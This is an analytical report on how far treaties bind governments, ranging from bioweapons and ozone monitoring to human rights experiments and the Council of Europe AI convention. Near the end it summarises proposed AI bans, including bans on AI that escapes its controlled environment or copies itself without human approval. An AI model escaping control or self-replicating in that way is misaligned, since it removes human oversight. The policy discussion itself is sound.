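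The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in March 1975, after it had begun expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be civilian. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a military accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders had no right to inspect the site.

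Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), after Russia let them visit. They mapped where the victims had been and compared the locations with weather records. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military facility, and farm animals had died farther along the same line.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme in 1989 from a defector, the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after ratification. During those 17 years, no Soviet newspaper, court or legislature could have exposed it, and the treaty created no outside body to do so.

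Inspections might have deterred the Soviet biological weapons programme or found it sooner, but neither was certain. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was for weapons, while their hosts continued to deny it. Fermenters used to make biological weapons can also make vaccines, so inspectors who enter a building cannot always tell what it is for.

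### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It has halted 99% of their production worldwide, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). One of these chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The parties reported that CFC-11 production had been close to zero since 2006.

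In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues found from air samples that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably producing it again without reporting it.

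In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Air arriving from eastern China contained more CFC-11 than expected. Using a model of the winds to work back to the source, they estimated that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

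Emissions then fell. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) estimated, from the same two stations, what eastern China emitted in each period.

| Period | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|
| 2008 to 2012 | About 7,200 tonnes a year |
| 2019 | About 5,000 tonnes |

The 2019 figure was about 10,000 tonnes below the yearly average for 2014 to 2017. Air sampling may not be the only reason for the fall. In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published admissions by Chinese foam companies that they were using CFC-11, and the Chinese government began to inspect factories and close illegal plants. But the agency was following up the scientists' discovery, and the timing makes exposure the most likely reason for the fall.

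China has far less domestic oversight than any partial democracy, yet outsiders found the breach and it stopped within about two years of the first publication. The gas drifted across the border, so outsiders could detect it without entering China or relying on witnesses or courts there. The offenders were also private companies, which Beijing had little reason to protect and could punish without giving up anything it wanted. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, would have had to give up its own weapons programme. Knowing about a breach helps most when the government is willing to end it, or when other states can put enough pressure on it to do so.

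Police torture leaves no trace that a monitoring station abroad can measure, and the offenders work for the state. Inspectors therefore have to enter the cells. *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's study of 16 countries over three decades, found that independent visits to places of detention helped to reduce torture. Practical safeguards, such as prompt access to a lawyer and a doctor, mattered more, and national complaints bodies had no measurable effect. Both visits and safeguards require the government to let outsiders in.

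Even for gases, detection depends on where the instruments are. The stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind of Shandong. Their measurements could not account for the rest of the global increase, and large parts of the world have no comparable coverage. Doniger, Fralick and Kaur (2025) point out in *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky* that the protocol relies on scientific institutions outside the treaty, which need upkeep and funding.

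## Whether citizens use a ratified treaty

Even when outsiders expose a breach, someone inside the country usually has to act on it. According to mobilisation theory, people learn about the treaty, think less of a government that breaks it, and then sue, vote or protest. Most cross-country studies compare only ratification and state conduct, without measuring the steps between them. Survey experiments can test whether knowing about a treaty changes people's opinions, and case studies can trace how people used one.

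### Telling people about the torture convention

Between 2005 and 2011, Simmons asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit abusive interrogation even if that made it harder to collect intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, also read that the torture convention outlaws such abuse and that their country has ratified it. The two halves should otherwise have been alike, so comparing them avoids the selection problem that arises in comparisons of states.

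| Should the country limit abuse? | US, not told | US, told | Colombia, not told | Colombia, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 56% | 67% | 37% | 50% |
| Possibly | 28% | 23% | 21% | 31% |
| No | 13% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Don't know | 3% | 3% | 12% | 3% |

Support rose by 11 percentage points in the United States and 13 in Colombia, where the share who said no also fell by almost half. Simmons takes this as a sign of "audience costs", the support a government loses at home when it breaks a public commitment.

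Her respondents were students and staff at the University of Illinois and people attending academic conferences, mostly on international relations, in California, Rhode Island and Bogotá. They probably know and care more about treaties than typical citizens do. The Colombian question concerned people accused of terrorism or drug trafficking and mentioned torture, while the American one mentioned only psychological abuse. The added sentence told respondents both that the abuse was illegal and that their country had ratified the ban, so they may have reacted to either fact.

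A much larger experiment gives similar results for ordinary citizens. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated four survey experiments in seven democracies. In one, first run in the United States by the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace, people read about torturing captured fighters for information. Some also read that torture violates international law that their country has committed to follow in several treaties. About 3,000 people answered in each country. The supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, reports support for torture on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest support.

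| Country | Average support for torture | Effect of being told about the treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.3 | -0.44 |
| Brazil | 2.1 | -0.25 |
| United States | 2.7 | -0.23 |
| Israel | 3.2 | -0.14 |
| Japan | 2.0 | -0.11 |
| India | 3.6 | -0.09 |
| Germany | 2.0 | -0.08 |

Support for torture fell in every country, though the German and Indian results were of borderline statistical significance. The combined effect was -0.19, equivalent to about one person in five moving one step towards opposing torture. People who felt more strongly that states should obey international law reacted more.

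Freedom House rates only two of these countries, Nigeria and India, Partly Free. The effect was largest in Nigeria and among the smallest in India, so the experiment gives no reason to expect partial democracies to respond alike. It also left out most partial democracies, because Bassan-Nygate and colleagues considered only countries that scored at least 6 on Polity and preferred those with large economies. They recruited people online, so their sample is likely to be less representative of Nigeria, where many people are rarely online, than of Germany.

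### When a legal duty makes people angrier

*Violence, Nonviolence, and the Effects of International Human Rights Law* (Lupu and Wallace 2019) reports experiments on repression in India, Israel and Argentina. Indians approved less of their government when they learned that it had violated international law, but the same information probably raised approval in Israel. The Indian result fits that of the larger experiment, while the Israeli result seems to contradict it.

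However, Bassan-Nygate and colleagues asked people whether they supported a method of interrogation, while Lupu and Wallace asked them to judge a government that was already repressing its opponents. People may accept a rule against torture and still rally behind their government once somebody accuses it of breaking the law. If so, campaigners would do better to bring up the treaty while a policy is still under discussion, though neither experiment tested timing.

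Across the three countries, people supported repression more when the opposition had used violence. This complicates mobilisation theory, because if ratification encourages protest and some protesters turn violent, the government may gain more support from the violence than it loses by breaking the treaty.

The clearest backlash comes from Turkey. For Cope and Crabtree (2020), in *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law*, pollsters interviewed 1,335 people across the country in September 2017. They asked each person to imagine that the government had decided to turn away new refugees from Syria. Interviewers then either added nothing or read out one of four statements:

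- International law obliges Turkey to accept all arriving refugees.
- International law does not oblige Turkey to accept them.
- Many other countries have taken in Syrian refugees and plan to continue.
- Turkey, like many other countries, has promised to accept them.

Cope and Crabtree could defend both of the first two statements because Turkey made a reservation when it accepted the wider refugee rules of 1967. The reservation kept Turkey's duties limited to refugees from Europe, and lawyers disagree about whether Turkey was entitled to make it.

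People who heard no statement rated the policy of turning refugees away about 4.0 out of 5 on average, while those who heard that it would break international law rated it 4.26. Cope and Crabtree had predicted in their registered plan that this statement would lower the rating. The other three statements had no clear effect.

The reaction was strongest among people who had voted for the AKP, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party. The statement about Turkey's legal duty raised their support for turning refugees away by 0.44, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.12 among everyone else. Cope and Crabtree attribute this to nationalism and to resentment of international bodies that many Turks regard as controlled by the West. But the interviewer had just described the policy as the government's own decision, so AKP voters may instead have been defending their party. Cope and Crabtree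 also divided the sample by party only after seeing the surprising result, and a significant effect in one group but not in the other does not prove that the groups differ.

In this experiment, the government's own supporters liked the policy more when they heard that it was illegal. If the finding holds, it counts against the idea that voters enforce treaties in partial democracies, because a government there can often ignore its opponents and has most to fear from losing its supporters.

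The statement about a promise did not produce the backlash that the statement about law did, and the difference between their effects was significant. A ratified treaty is both a law and a promise, so campaigners in a country like Turkey might at least avoid a backlash by emphasising the promise.

Refugee law may also be a special case, because it requires a state to help foreigners, while a ban on torture protects the state's own citizens too. But even on refugees, backlash is not inevitable. *Rulers or Rules?* (Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim 2020) reports experiments in the United States, Australia and India in which people also learned which policy their national leaders favoured. International law still changed some voters' minds when it conflicted with the leaders' position.

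### Who trusts the source

In Pakistan, the effect depended on what people already thought of the United Nations. OpenGlobalRights' *Using experiments to improve women's rights in Pakistan* describes a survey of 614 students and teachers on university campuses in Islamabad in the winter of 2014 to 2015. Respondents considered four proposals for women's rights, such as raising the minimum age of marriage for girls from 16 to 18 and ending pardons for "honour" crimes. On average, 48% agreed with the proposals, compared with 65% of those told that the proposals came from the UN.

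The full study, *United Nations endorsement and support for human rights* (Anjum, Chilton and Usman, 2021), found that people told about the UN's role were also more willing to act to help get the reforms carried out. This is closer to mobilisation than a change of opinion is, although saying that one would act is much easier than acting. Being told about the UN's role had no effect on people who had no confidence in the UN beforehand.

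The experiment tested the effect of the UN's endorsement, not ratification. Pakistan joined the women's convention in 1996, but respondents did not need to know that. The sample was also highly educated, because the researchers held interviews only on campuses to keep their interviewers safe. In Turkey, less educated people were among those who reacted against international law, so the result from Islamabad may not hold in rural Pakistan.

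Direct experience of violence can also make people wary of an international institution. Chapman and Chaudoin (2017), in *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions*, studied attitudes to the International Criminal Court in Kyrgyzstan, which had recently suffered serious civil violence. They compared people asked about investigations abroad with people asked about one closer to home. They argue that both victims and perpetrators can be hesitant about the court when its work affects them directly. A victim may want justice but fear that an investigation will restart the fighting, so the people with the strongest legal claim are not always the most eager to use it.

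### From an answer to an action

These experiments tell participants about the treaty, but citizens may not hear about it when their government ratifies it. In Simmons's Colombian sample, the news raised support for limits on interrogation by 13 points. If it had the same effect in a country where only one adult in ten heard it, overall support there would rise by 1.3 points. Where the press is restricted, fewer people may hear about the treaty, and those who do may hear only the government's version.

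A shift in opinion can still matter if it reaches judges, legislators and lawyers, because a few of them who take the treaty seriously can do more than thousands of voters who mildly approve of it. Simmons's conference audiences may resemble these professionals more than they resemble the public. But a survey answer, unlike a ruling against the government, has no consequences for the person who gives it.

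### Chile: a dictator's own treaty

Simmons points out that when Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the torture convention, he did not expect later governments to use it to hold him accountable. She includes Chile among her country studies because statistics cannot show how people used the treaty.

The first court to apply the Convention against Torture against Pinochet was abroad. After British police arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge, the House of Lords ruled that he could be extradited only for torture allegedly committed after late 1988, when the convention bound Britain, Spain and Chile. This excluded most of the charges, since the worst abuses had come in the 1970s. The ruling is unusually direct evidence that ratification had a legal effect, because the date of ratification largely determined which charges survived. Pinochet still went home in 2000,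 after the British government decided that he was too ill to stand trial.

In Chile, a 1989 constitutional amendment required all state bodies to respect the rights in ratified treaties. Lawyers for victims and their families could therefore cite treaties when asking judges not to apply the amnesty that the dictatorship had granted itself in 1978. The legislature made torture a specific crime in 1998, and the Supreme Court removed Pinochet's immunity in 2000. In October 2006 a Chilean judge charged him with torture at Villa Grimaldi, a former secret prison. Pinochet died two months later, before any trial.

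The treaty clearly gave lawyers an argument, but it is much harder to tell whether it reduced torture. The dictatorship ended in 1990, which alone could explain most of the improvement. The arrest in London also showed Chilean judges that a prosecution was possible, and by then reforms had begun to change the courts. Most of the prosecutions concerned crimes committed before ratification, so they are weak evidence of how the police behaved afterwards.

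### Colombia: from a convention to a constitution

Colombia ratified CEDAW, the women's convention, in 1982. Simmons uses contraception and other reproductive health care there as an extended example of how a treaty can influence constitutional law.

Women's groups used CEDAW to support their demands when they lobbied the assembly that wrote a new constitution in 1991. The constitution forbids discrimination against women and gives couples the right to decide freely how many children to have. It also gives ratified human rights treaties priority in domestic law, and any citizen can ask the Constitutional Court to strike down a statute.

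In 2005 the lawyer Mónica Roa used that procedure to challenge Colombia's total ban on abortion, citing CEDAW and other treaties. The next year the court allowed abortion when a pregnancy endangered the woman's life or health, when it resulted from rape or incest, and when the fetus could not survive. In 2022, in a case brought by women's groups, it allowed abortion for any reason up to 24 weeks.

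Colombia had an armed conflict and a Partly Free rating from Freedom House when the court made its first ruling. The case therefore shows that people in a partial democracy can use a treaty, at least where one court is strong enough. But the constitution came out of a political crisis unrelated to CEDAW, and a court with the same powers might have reached similar decisions from the constitution alone.

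CEDAW explains the spread of contraception even less well. Profamilia, a private organisation, had provided contraceptives since 1965, and their use had risen long before ratification. The treaty probably affected the wording of women's legal rights more than the number of women who could get contraceptives.

### Israel: keeping a judgment in place

Israel had stronger courts and elections than Chile or Colombia when it ratified the torture convention in 1991, though people in the Palestinian territories it occupied could not vote in those elections. In 1987 an official commission had allowed the security service to use "moderate physical pressure" on suspects. The campaign group Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and other petitioners challenged the service's methods in the High Court. In 1999 the judges banned violent shaking, painful positions and several other methods.

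The judges mentioned Israel's treaties but based their decision mainly on the lack of a domestic statute authorising the methods. They added that the legislature, the Knesset, could try to pass one. According to Cope and Crabtree's summary of Simmons's account, activists then used the torture convention to successfully press the Knesset not to overrule the court.

In this case the treaty helped people defend a reform they had won on other grounds. The Knesset may also have not acted because the court had left open a defence of necessity for interrogators who used force to prevent an imminent attack, so the security service had less need of a new law. The judgment did not end abuse. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture expressed deep concern about reports of organised and widespread torture of Palestinian detainees.

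A capable court mattered in each of the three countries, and in Chile foreign judges acted first. Simmons chose these countries to examine how a treaty can work, so the cases are not evidence of how often similar campaigns fail. A failed campaign may leave only a rejected petition that few researchers see.

### Treaty language in national law

Colombia was probably not an exception, since Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons found that states that ratified the ICCPR later wrote constitutions closer to it. Simmons says their data cover 549 of the 801 constitutional systems that states have had since 1789. Thania Sanchez did a similar study of criminal codes in Latin America. Simmons reports that ratifying the torture convention led to changes in many, but not all, of these codes.

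Similar wording does not prove that anybody relied on the treaty. Drafters often copy other constitutions, so a country can pick up the covenant's language from a neighbour without consulting the covenant. The wording matters most when somebody can use it, as Roa did.

*The Impact of the United Nations Human Rights Treaties on the Domestic Level*, by Christof Heyns, Frans Viljoen and Rachel Murray (2024), takes a more detailed look at the main UN treaties in 20 countries, four from each of the UN's five regions. The countries include long-established democracies such as Canada and Finland, but also Colombia, Mexico, the Philippines, Senegal and Zambia. Researchers who know each country trace references to the treaties in its laws, court decisions, government policies and the work of campaigners.

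The book returns to countries that Heyns and Viljoen first studied two decades earlier. They found then that treaties had the most influence where states had made the rules part of their own law, and that committee reviews and individual complaints had made little demonstrable difference. This fits the case of Colombia, where the constitution and its court brought about most of the change.

This method can find uses of a treaty that a yearly torture score would miss, and it can show which lawyer or minister relied on the text. It is less reliable for establishing what would have happened without the treaty. A judge may cite a convention to strengthen a decision she has already reached, and a ministry may mention one in a policy it had planned for years, so counting such references will tend to overstate the treaty's effect. The count can also miss officials who quietly dropped a bad proposal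 because of the treaty, which tends to understate the effect.

### When a government wants to leave

People can use a treaty only while their government remains bound by it, and some treaties are harder to leave than others. The ICCPR has no withdrawal clause, and after North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee declared that parties could not withdraw. A state can leave the International Criminal Court by giving a year's notice, but the court can still try crimes committed while the state was a member.

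Five states have given notice since 2016. The ratings in the table are Freedom House's at the time.

| State | Year of notice | Rating | What happened at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 2016 | Not Free | Parliament voted to leave | Left in 2017 |
| South Africa | 2016 | Free | A court required parliament's approval | Cancelled notice in 2017 |
| Gambia | 2016 | Not Free | The president lost an election | Cancelled notice in 2017 |
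| Philippines | 2018 | Partly Free | The Supreme Court did not stop the exit | Left in 2019 |
| Hungary | 2025 | Partly Free | Parliament approved the exit | Notice due to take effect in June 2026 |

In September 2025 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving the International Criminal Court immediately, although the Rome Statute requires a year's notice.

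South Africa tried to leave the treaty after a legal organisation had used it successfully in court. In 2015, Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, attended a summit in Johannesburg although the International Criminal Court had issued warrants for his arrest. The Southern Africa Litigation Centre obtained a South African court order barring him from leaving the country. The government let him fly home, and the Supreme Court of Appeal later ruled that the failure to arrest him had been unlawful. Seven months after that ruling, the government gave notice of withdrawal. The opposition Democratic Alliance challenged the notice, and in February 2017 the High Court held that the government needed parliament's approval to leave.

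Lawyers had made the treaty so burdensome that the government wanted to leave, and then used the courts to stop it from leaving. In a country with weaker courts, the same campaign might have led the government to withdraw.

Gambia, by contrast, stayed in the treaty because its government changed. President Yahya Jammeh gave notice of withdrawal in November 2016 and lost an election three weeks later. He tried to remain in power until neighbouring states sent troops, and his successor cancelled the withdrawal. The one-year notice period gave voters time to change the government, but the neighbouring states helped to enforce the election result.

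The treaty still mattered after the Philippines left the International Criminal Court. President Rodrigo Duterte announced the withdrawal in March 2018, a month after the court's prosecutor began a preliminary examination of killings in his campaign against drugs. Senators and others asked the Philippine Supreme Court to block the withdrawal, but the justices did not rule until 2021, two years after it took effect. They dismissed the petitions as moot but said the government still had to cooperate with the international court over crimes committed while the country was a member.

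In March 2025, Philippine police arrested Duterte on a warrant from the International Criminal Court and put him on a plane to The Hague. By then his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had fallen out with the Duterte family. This quarrel best explains why the government was willing to hand him over. But without ratification in 2011, there would probably have been no case for it to assist. A rival government could still use the commitment later, even though it had not prevented thousands of killings.

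Turkey's exit from the Istanbul Convention shows how quickly a president who faces little resistance can withdraw a country from a treaty. This Council of Europe treaty requires states to prevent violence against women, protect victims and prosecute offenders. Turkey was the first country to ratify it, in 2012, and no member of parliament voted against it. In March 2021, President Erdoğan withdrew Turkey by presidential decision, and the exit took effect that July.

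Women's groups, bar associations and opposition parties asked the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, to cancel the decision. They argued that because parliament had approved the treaty, the president could not withdraw from it on his own. A similar argument had succeeded in South Africa. A panel of the court rejected the challenge by three votes to two in 2022, and Turkey remains outside the convention.

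Some of what the convention had encouraged continued after Turkey withdrew. A 2012 law that lets officials order violent men to stay away from their victims remains in force, and in 2022 parliament made stalking a crime. Both laws make it hard to tell what the withdrawal changed. We Will Stop Femicide, a Turkish campaign group, counted 300 women killed by men in 2020, before the withdrawal, 280 in 2021 and 394 in 2024, with rises and falls in between. Economic trouble or better counting could also have contributed to the increase, so these figures alone do not show that leaving the treaty led to more killings.

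Latvia came close to leaving the same convention. Its parliament voted for withdrawal in October 2025, less than two years after ratification. Thousands of people protested in Riga, the president sent the law back, and legislators postponed the decision until after the October 2026 election. The Latvian president could slow the process because the law needed his signature, whereas in Turkey the president himself wanted to leave.

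Governments that control their courts often have no need to withdraw from human rights treaties. El Salvador is still a party to the ICCPR and the torture convention, but it no longer has an independent constitutional court to enforce them. Since March 2022, its government has detained tens of thousands of people under a state of emergency that the legislature keeps renewing, and human rights groups have documented torture and deaths in its prisons.

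## International AI agreements and the states they would bind

The first binding international treaty on AI has not yet entered into force, so nobody can test whether it changes what governments do. States began signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union (EU), has 46 member states and runs the European Court of Human Rights. It counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed the same 21, and only the EU had ratified (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*,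 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention enters into force at least three months after these conditions are met. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, it would enter into force on 1 May.

### What a party has to do

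The Council of Europe text (2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must require suitable transparency, protect privacy, guard against discrimination, and assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. People whose human rights an AI system has significantly affected should get enough information to contest the decision, and an authority to complain to. Parties must also try to keep AI from undermining elections or the independence of judges, and consider banning uses they find incompatible with human rights.

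Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a party whose laws already meet them need not change anything. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms this in its explanatory report and adds that the convention creates no new human rights. The convention is therefore a shallow treaty, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for a state that already regulates AI. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, which it passed two years before ratifying the convention.

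The convention could demand more of a partial democracy, because each party must have an independent body with the powers and money to oversee compliance. But a government that has filled its courts with allies can also fill an AI regulator with them, and outsiders could do little about it. Parties report within two years to a conference of other governments' representatives, whereas independent experts examine reports under the torture convention. Victims cannot complain to the conference, and the text provides for no inspections or fines. In Council of Europe states, a victim of unlawful AI surveillance could still go to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, but Americans and Japanese have no such court.

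Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, told SecurityWeek that the duties are "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubts anyone can enforce them. Chayes and Chayes listed vague language among the main causes of treaty breaches. In this case, vague language may lead to few recorded breaches, because a government can plausibly claim that almost any policy complies.

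### Companies, security services and unreleased models

If the police use facial recognition to identify people at a demonstration, the convention applies to them and to a private contractor that runs the system on their behalf.

The rules for a bank that uses AI to refuse loans depend on the country. Each party must address the risks from private companies' use of AI, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can be enough. A party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the full obligations, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The remaining 18 signatories had made no declaration by October 2026.

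The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the final draft does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The convention permits no reservations except one for federal states, but this choice has much the same effect as a reservation.

Governments also do not have to apply the convention to activities they consider necessary for national security, which could include an intelligence service scanning the same demonstration. The service must still respect international human rights law and the country's democratic institutions, and ordinary police work stays covered unless national security is at stake. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) therefore goes slightly too far in calling this a blanket exemption. But where judges are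 weak, the government will usually be the one to decide whether national security is at stake. National defence is outside the convention altogether.

A third exclusion, which matters more for advanced AI, covers research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore hardly applies to the training of new models, the stage that most proposals for binding limits would control.

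### Eight partial democracies among the signatories

Twenty states have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, not counting the EU. Freedom House's 2026 report rates eight of them Partly Free: Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. That is 40% of the signatory states, compared with a quarter of all countries. Because all eight belong to the Council of Europe, ratification by the EU and any four of them could bring the convention into force, even if no state that hosts a leading AI developer ratified it.

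The shared rating covers very different situations. Ukraine has held no national election since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, because martial law bars elections. Moldova held a competitive parliamentary election in 2025. Georgia signed the convention on the first day, and its authorities have since jailed opposition leaders and tightened the rules on foreign funding for citizen groups. A Georgian who wanted to use the convention against the government would struggle to find a well-funded organisation to bring the case or an independent judge to hear it.

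All of them except Armenia are also official candidates for EU membership, although Georgia's application has stalled. A candidate must adopt EU law, including the AI Act, before it joins. If Montenegro ratified the convention and then regulated facial recognition strictly, its wish to join the EU could explain the change just as well as the treaty could. Researchers faced the same selection problem in Eastern Europe after 1989.

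### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have the most advanced AI companies, and so far their governments have agreed mainly to talk. After a meeting in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

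On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets his remarks beside the report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In Xinhua's version, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, which is a general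 proposal rather than the specific military commitment Bessent described.

This difference matters because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A spoken promise can in principle bind a state too, but without an agreed text it is hard to prove what anyone promised. The dialogue sets no limits on AI systems and gives neither country anything to ratify. The two countries also continue to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

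### A promise from six companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

The accord is voluntary, and although a president signed it, it is neither a treaty nor a domestic law. The other signatories are companies, which cannot conclude treaties, and the United States has promised nothing to any other state. If OpenAI dismissed its auditor, China would have no legal grounds to complain. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a court could not fine a company for ignoring it, and the next president could drop it without asking Congress.

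The accord could still be a step towards a treaty, because a government that later promised other states outside audits would need companies that allow them. For now, the accord depends on the companies' interests and on what the public would think of a company that broke its word.

### Proposals for binding limits

Researchers and campaigners have made stronger proposals, many of which would limit computing power, meaning the number of calculations used to train a model. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a worldwide ban on developing AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computing power.

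Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, propose figures for such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is 20 times the proposed limit.

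A fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years and could become legal. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on better methods. That makes their proposal much more intrusive, because a government would have to control what scientists work on as well as what large data centres do.

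*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, instead proposes banning AI systems based on what they can do. It would prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for twenty years. It would also ban AI that can break out of its controlled environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. These bans address the danger more directly, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

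*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes that developers using more than a certain amount of computing be required to accept audits by a network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes could pause a project if they judged the risk unacceptable, but the paper does not propose a general ban.

Two public appeals leave the details to governments. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to prohibit. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself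 without human approval. With only weeks left before that deadline, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to a dialogue and an alert channel.

The choice of limit determines which states a treaty would bind in practice. A ban only on models larger than today's largest would affect a handful of countries, but Scher and colleagues propose monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. That much equipment costs several hundred thousand dollars, and universities and companies own it in many countries, including partial democracies with no leading AI developer.

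### Where the frontier is

Most leading developers are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or China (including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI). Google DeepMind is based in London. The Gulf states matter more for their data centres than for their developers. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 and its American partners are building a campus planned for five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, Humain, to build data centres on a similar scale. India and Malaysia are also attracting large projects.

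The table gives each country's 2026 ratings from Freedom House and V-Dem, and its rank in the 2025 *World Press Freedom Index* by Reporters Without Borders, from 1 (best) to 180.

| State | Freedom House | V-Dem | Press freedom rank | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Free | Electoral democracy | 20 | Signed |
| United States | Free | Electoral democracy | 57 | Signed |
| Malaysia | Partly Free | Electoral democracy | 88 | Not signed |
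| India | Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | 151 | Not signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Not Free | Closed autocracy | 162 | Not signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Not Free | Closed autocracy | 164 | Not signed |
| China | Not Free | Closed autocracy | 178 | Not signed |

The five states that have not signed did not help to negotiate the convention, so they cannot join until it is in force. Even then, they can join only by invitation, and every existing party must agree. France, the home of the developer Mistral AI, has not signed separately, but EU law binds it to agreements that the EU has ratified.

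Only India and Malaysia are partial democracies by Freedom House's rating. Indian journalists work under heavy pressure, but India holds competitive national elections and its Supreme Court can strike down laws. In 2018, Malaysian voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and the courts later sent former prime minister Najib Razak to prison for corruption. A citizen group in either country would have some chance of using an AI treaty against the government.

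The three autocracies offer much less. Freedom House's 2025 country reports describe courts under Communist Party control in China and judges with little independence from the rulers in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Voters cannot replace the national government in any of the three. Abu Dhabi has a separate commercial court that applies English common law and employs foreign judges. Like Singapore's courts, it can protect an American company's contract for a data centre, but that is little evidence of whether a local engineer could safely report the data centre for breaking a treaty.

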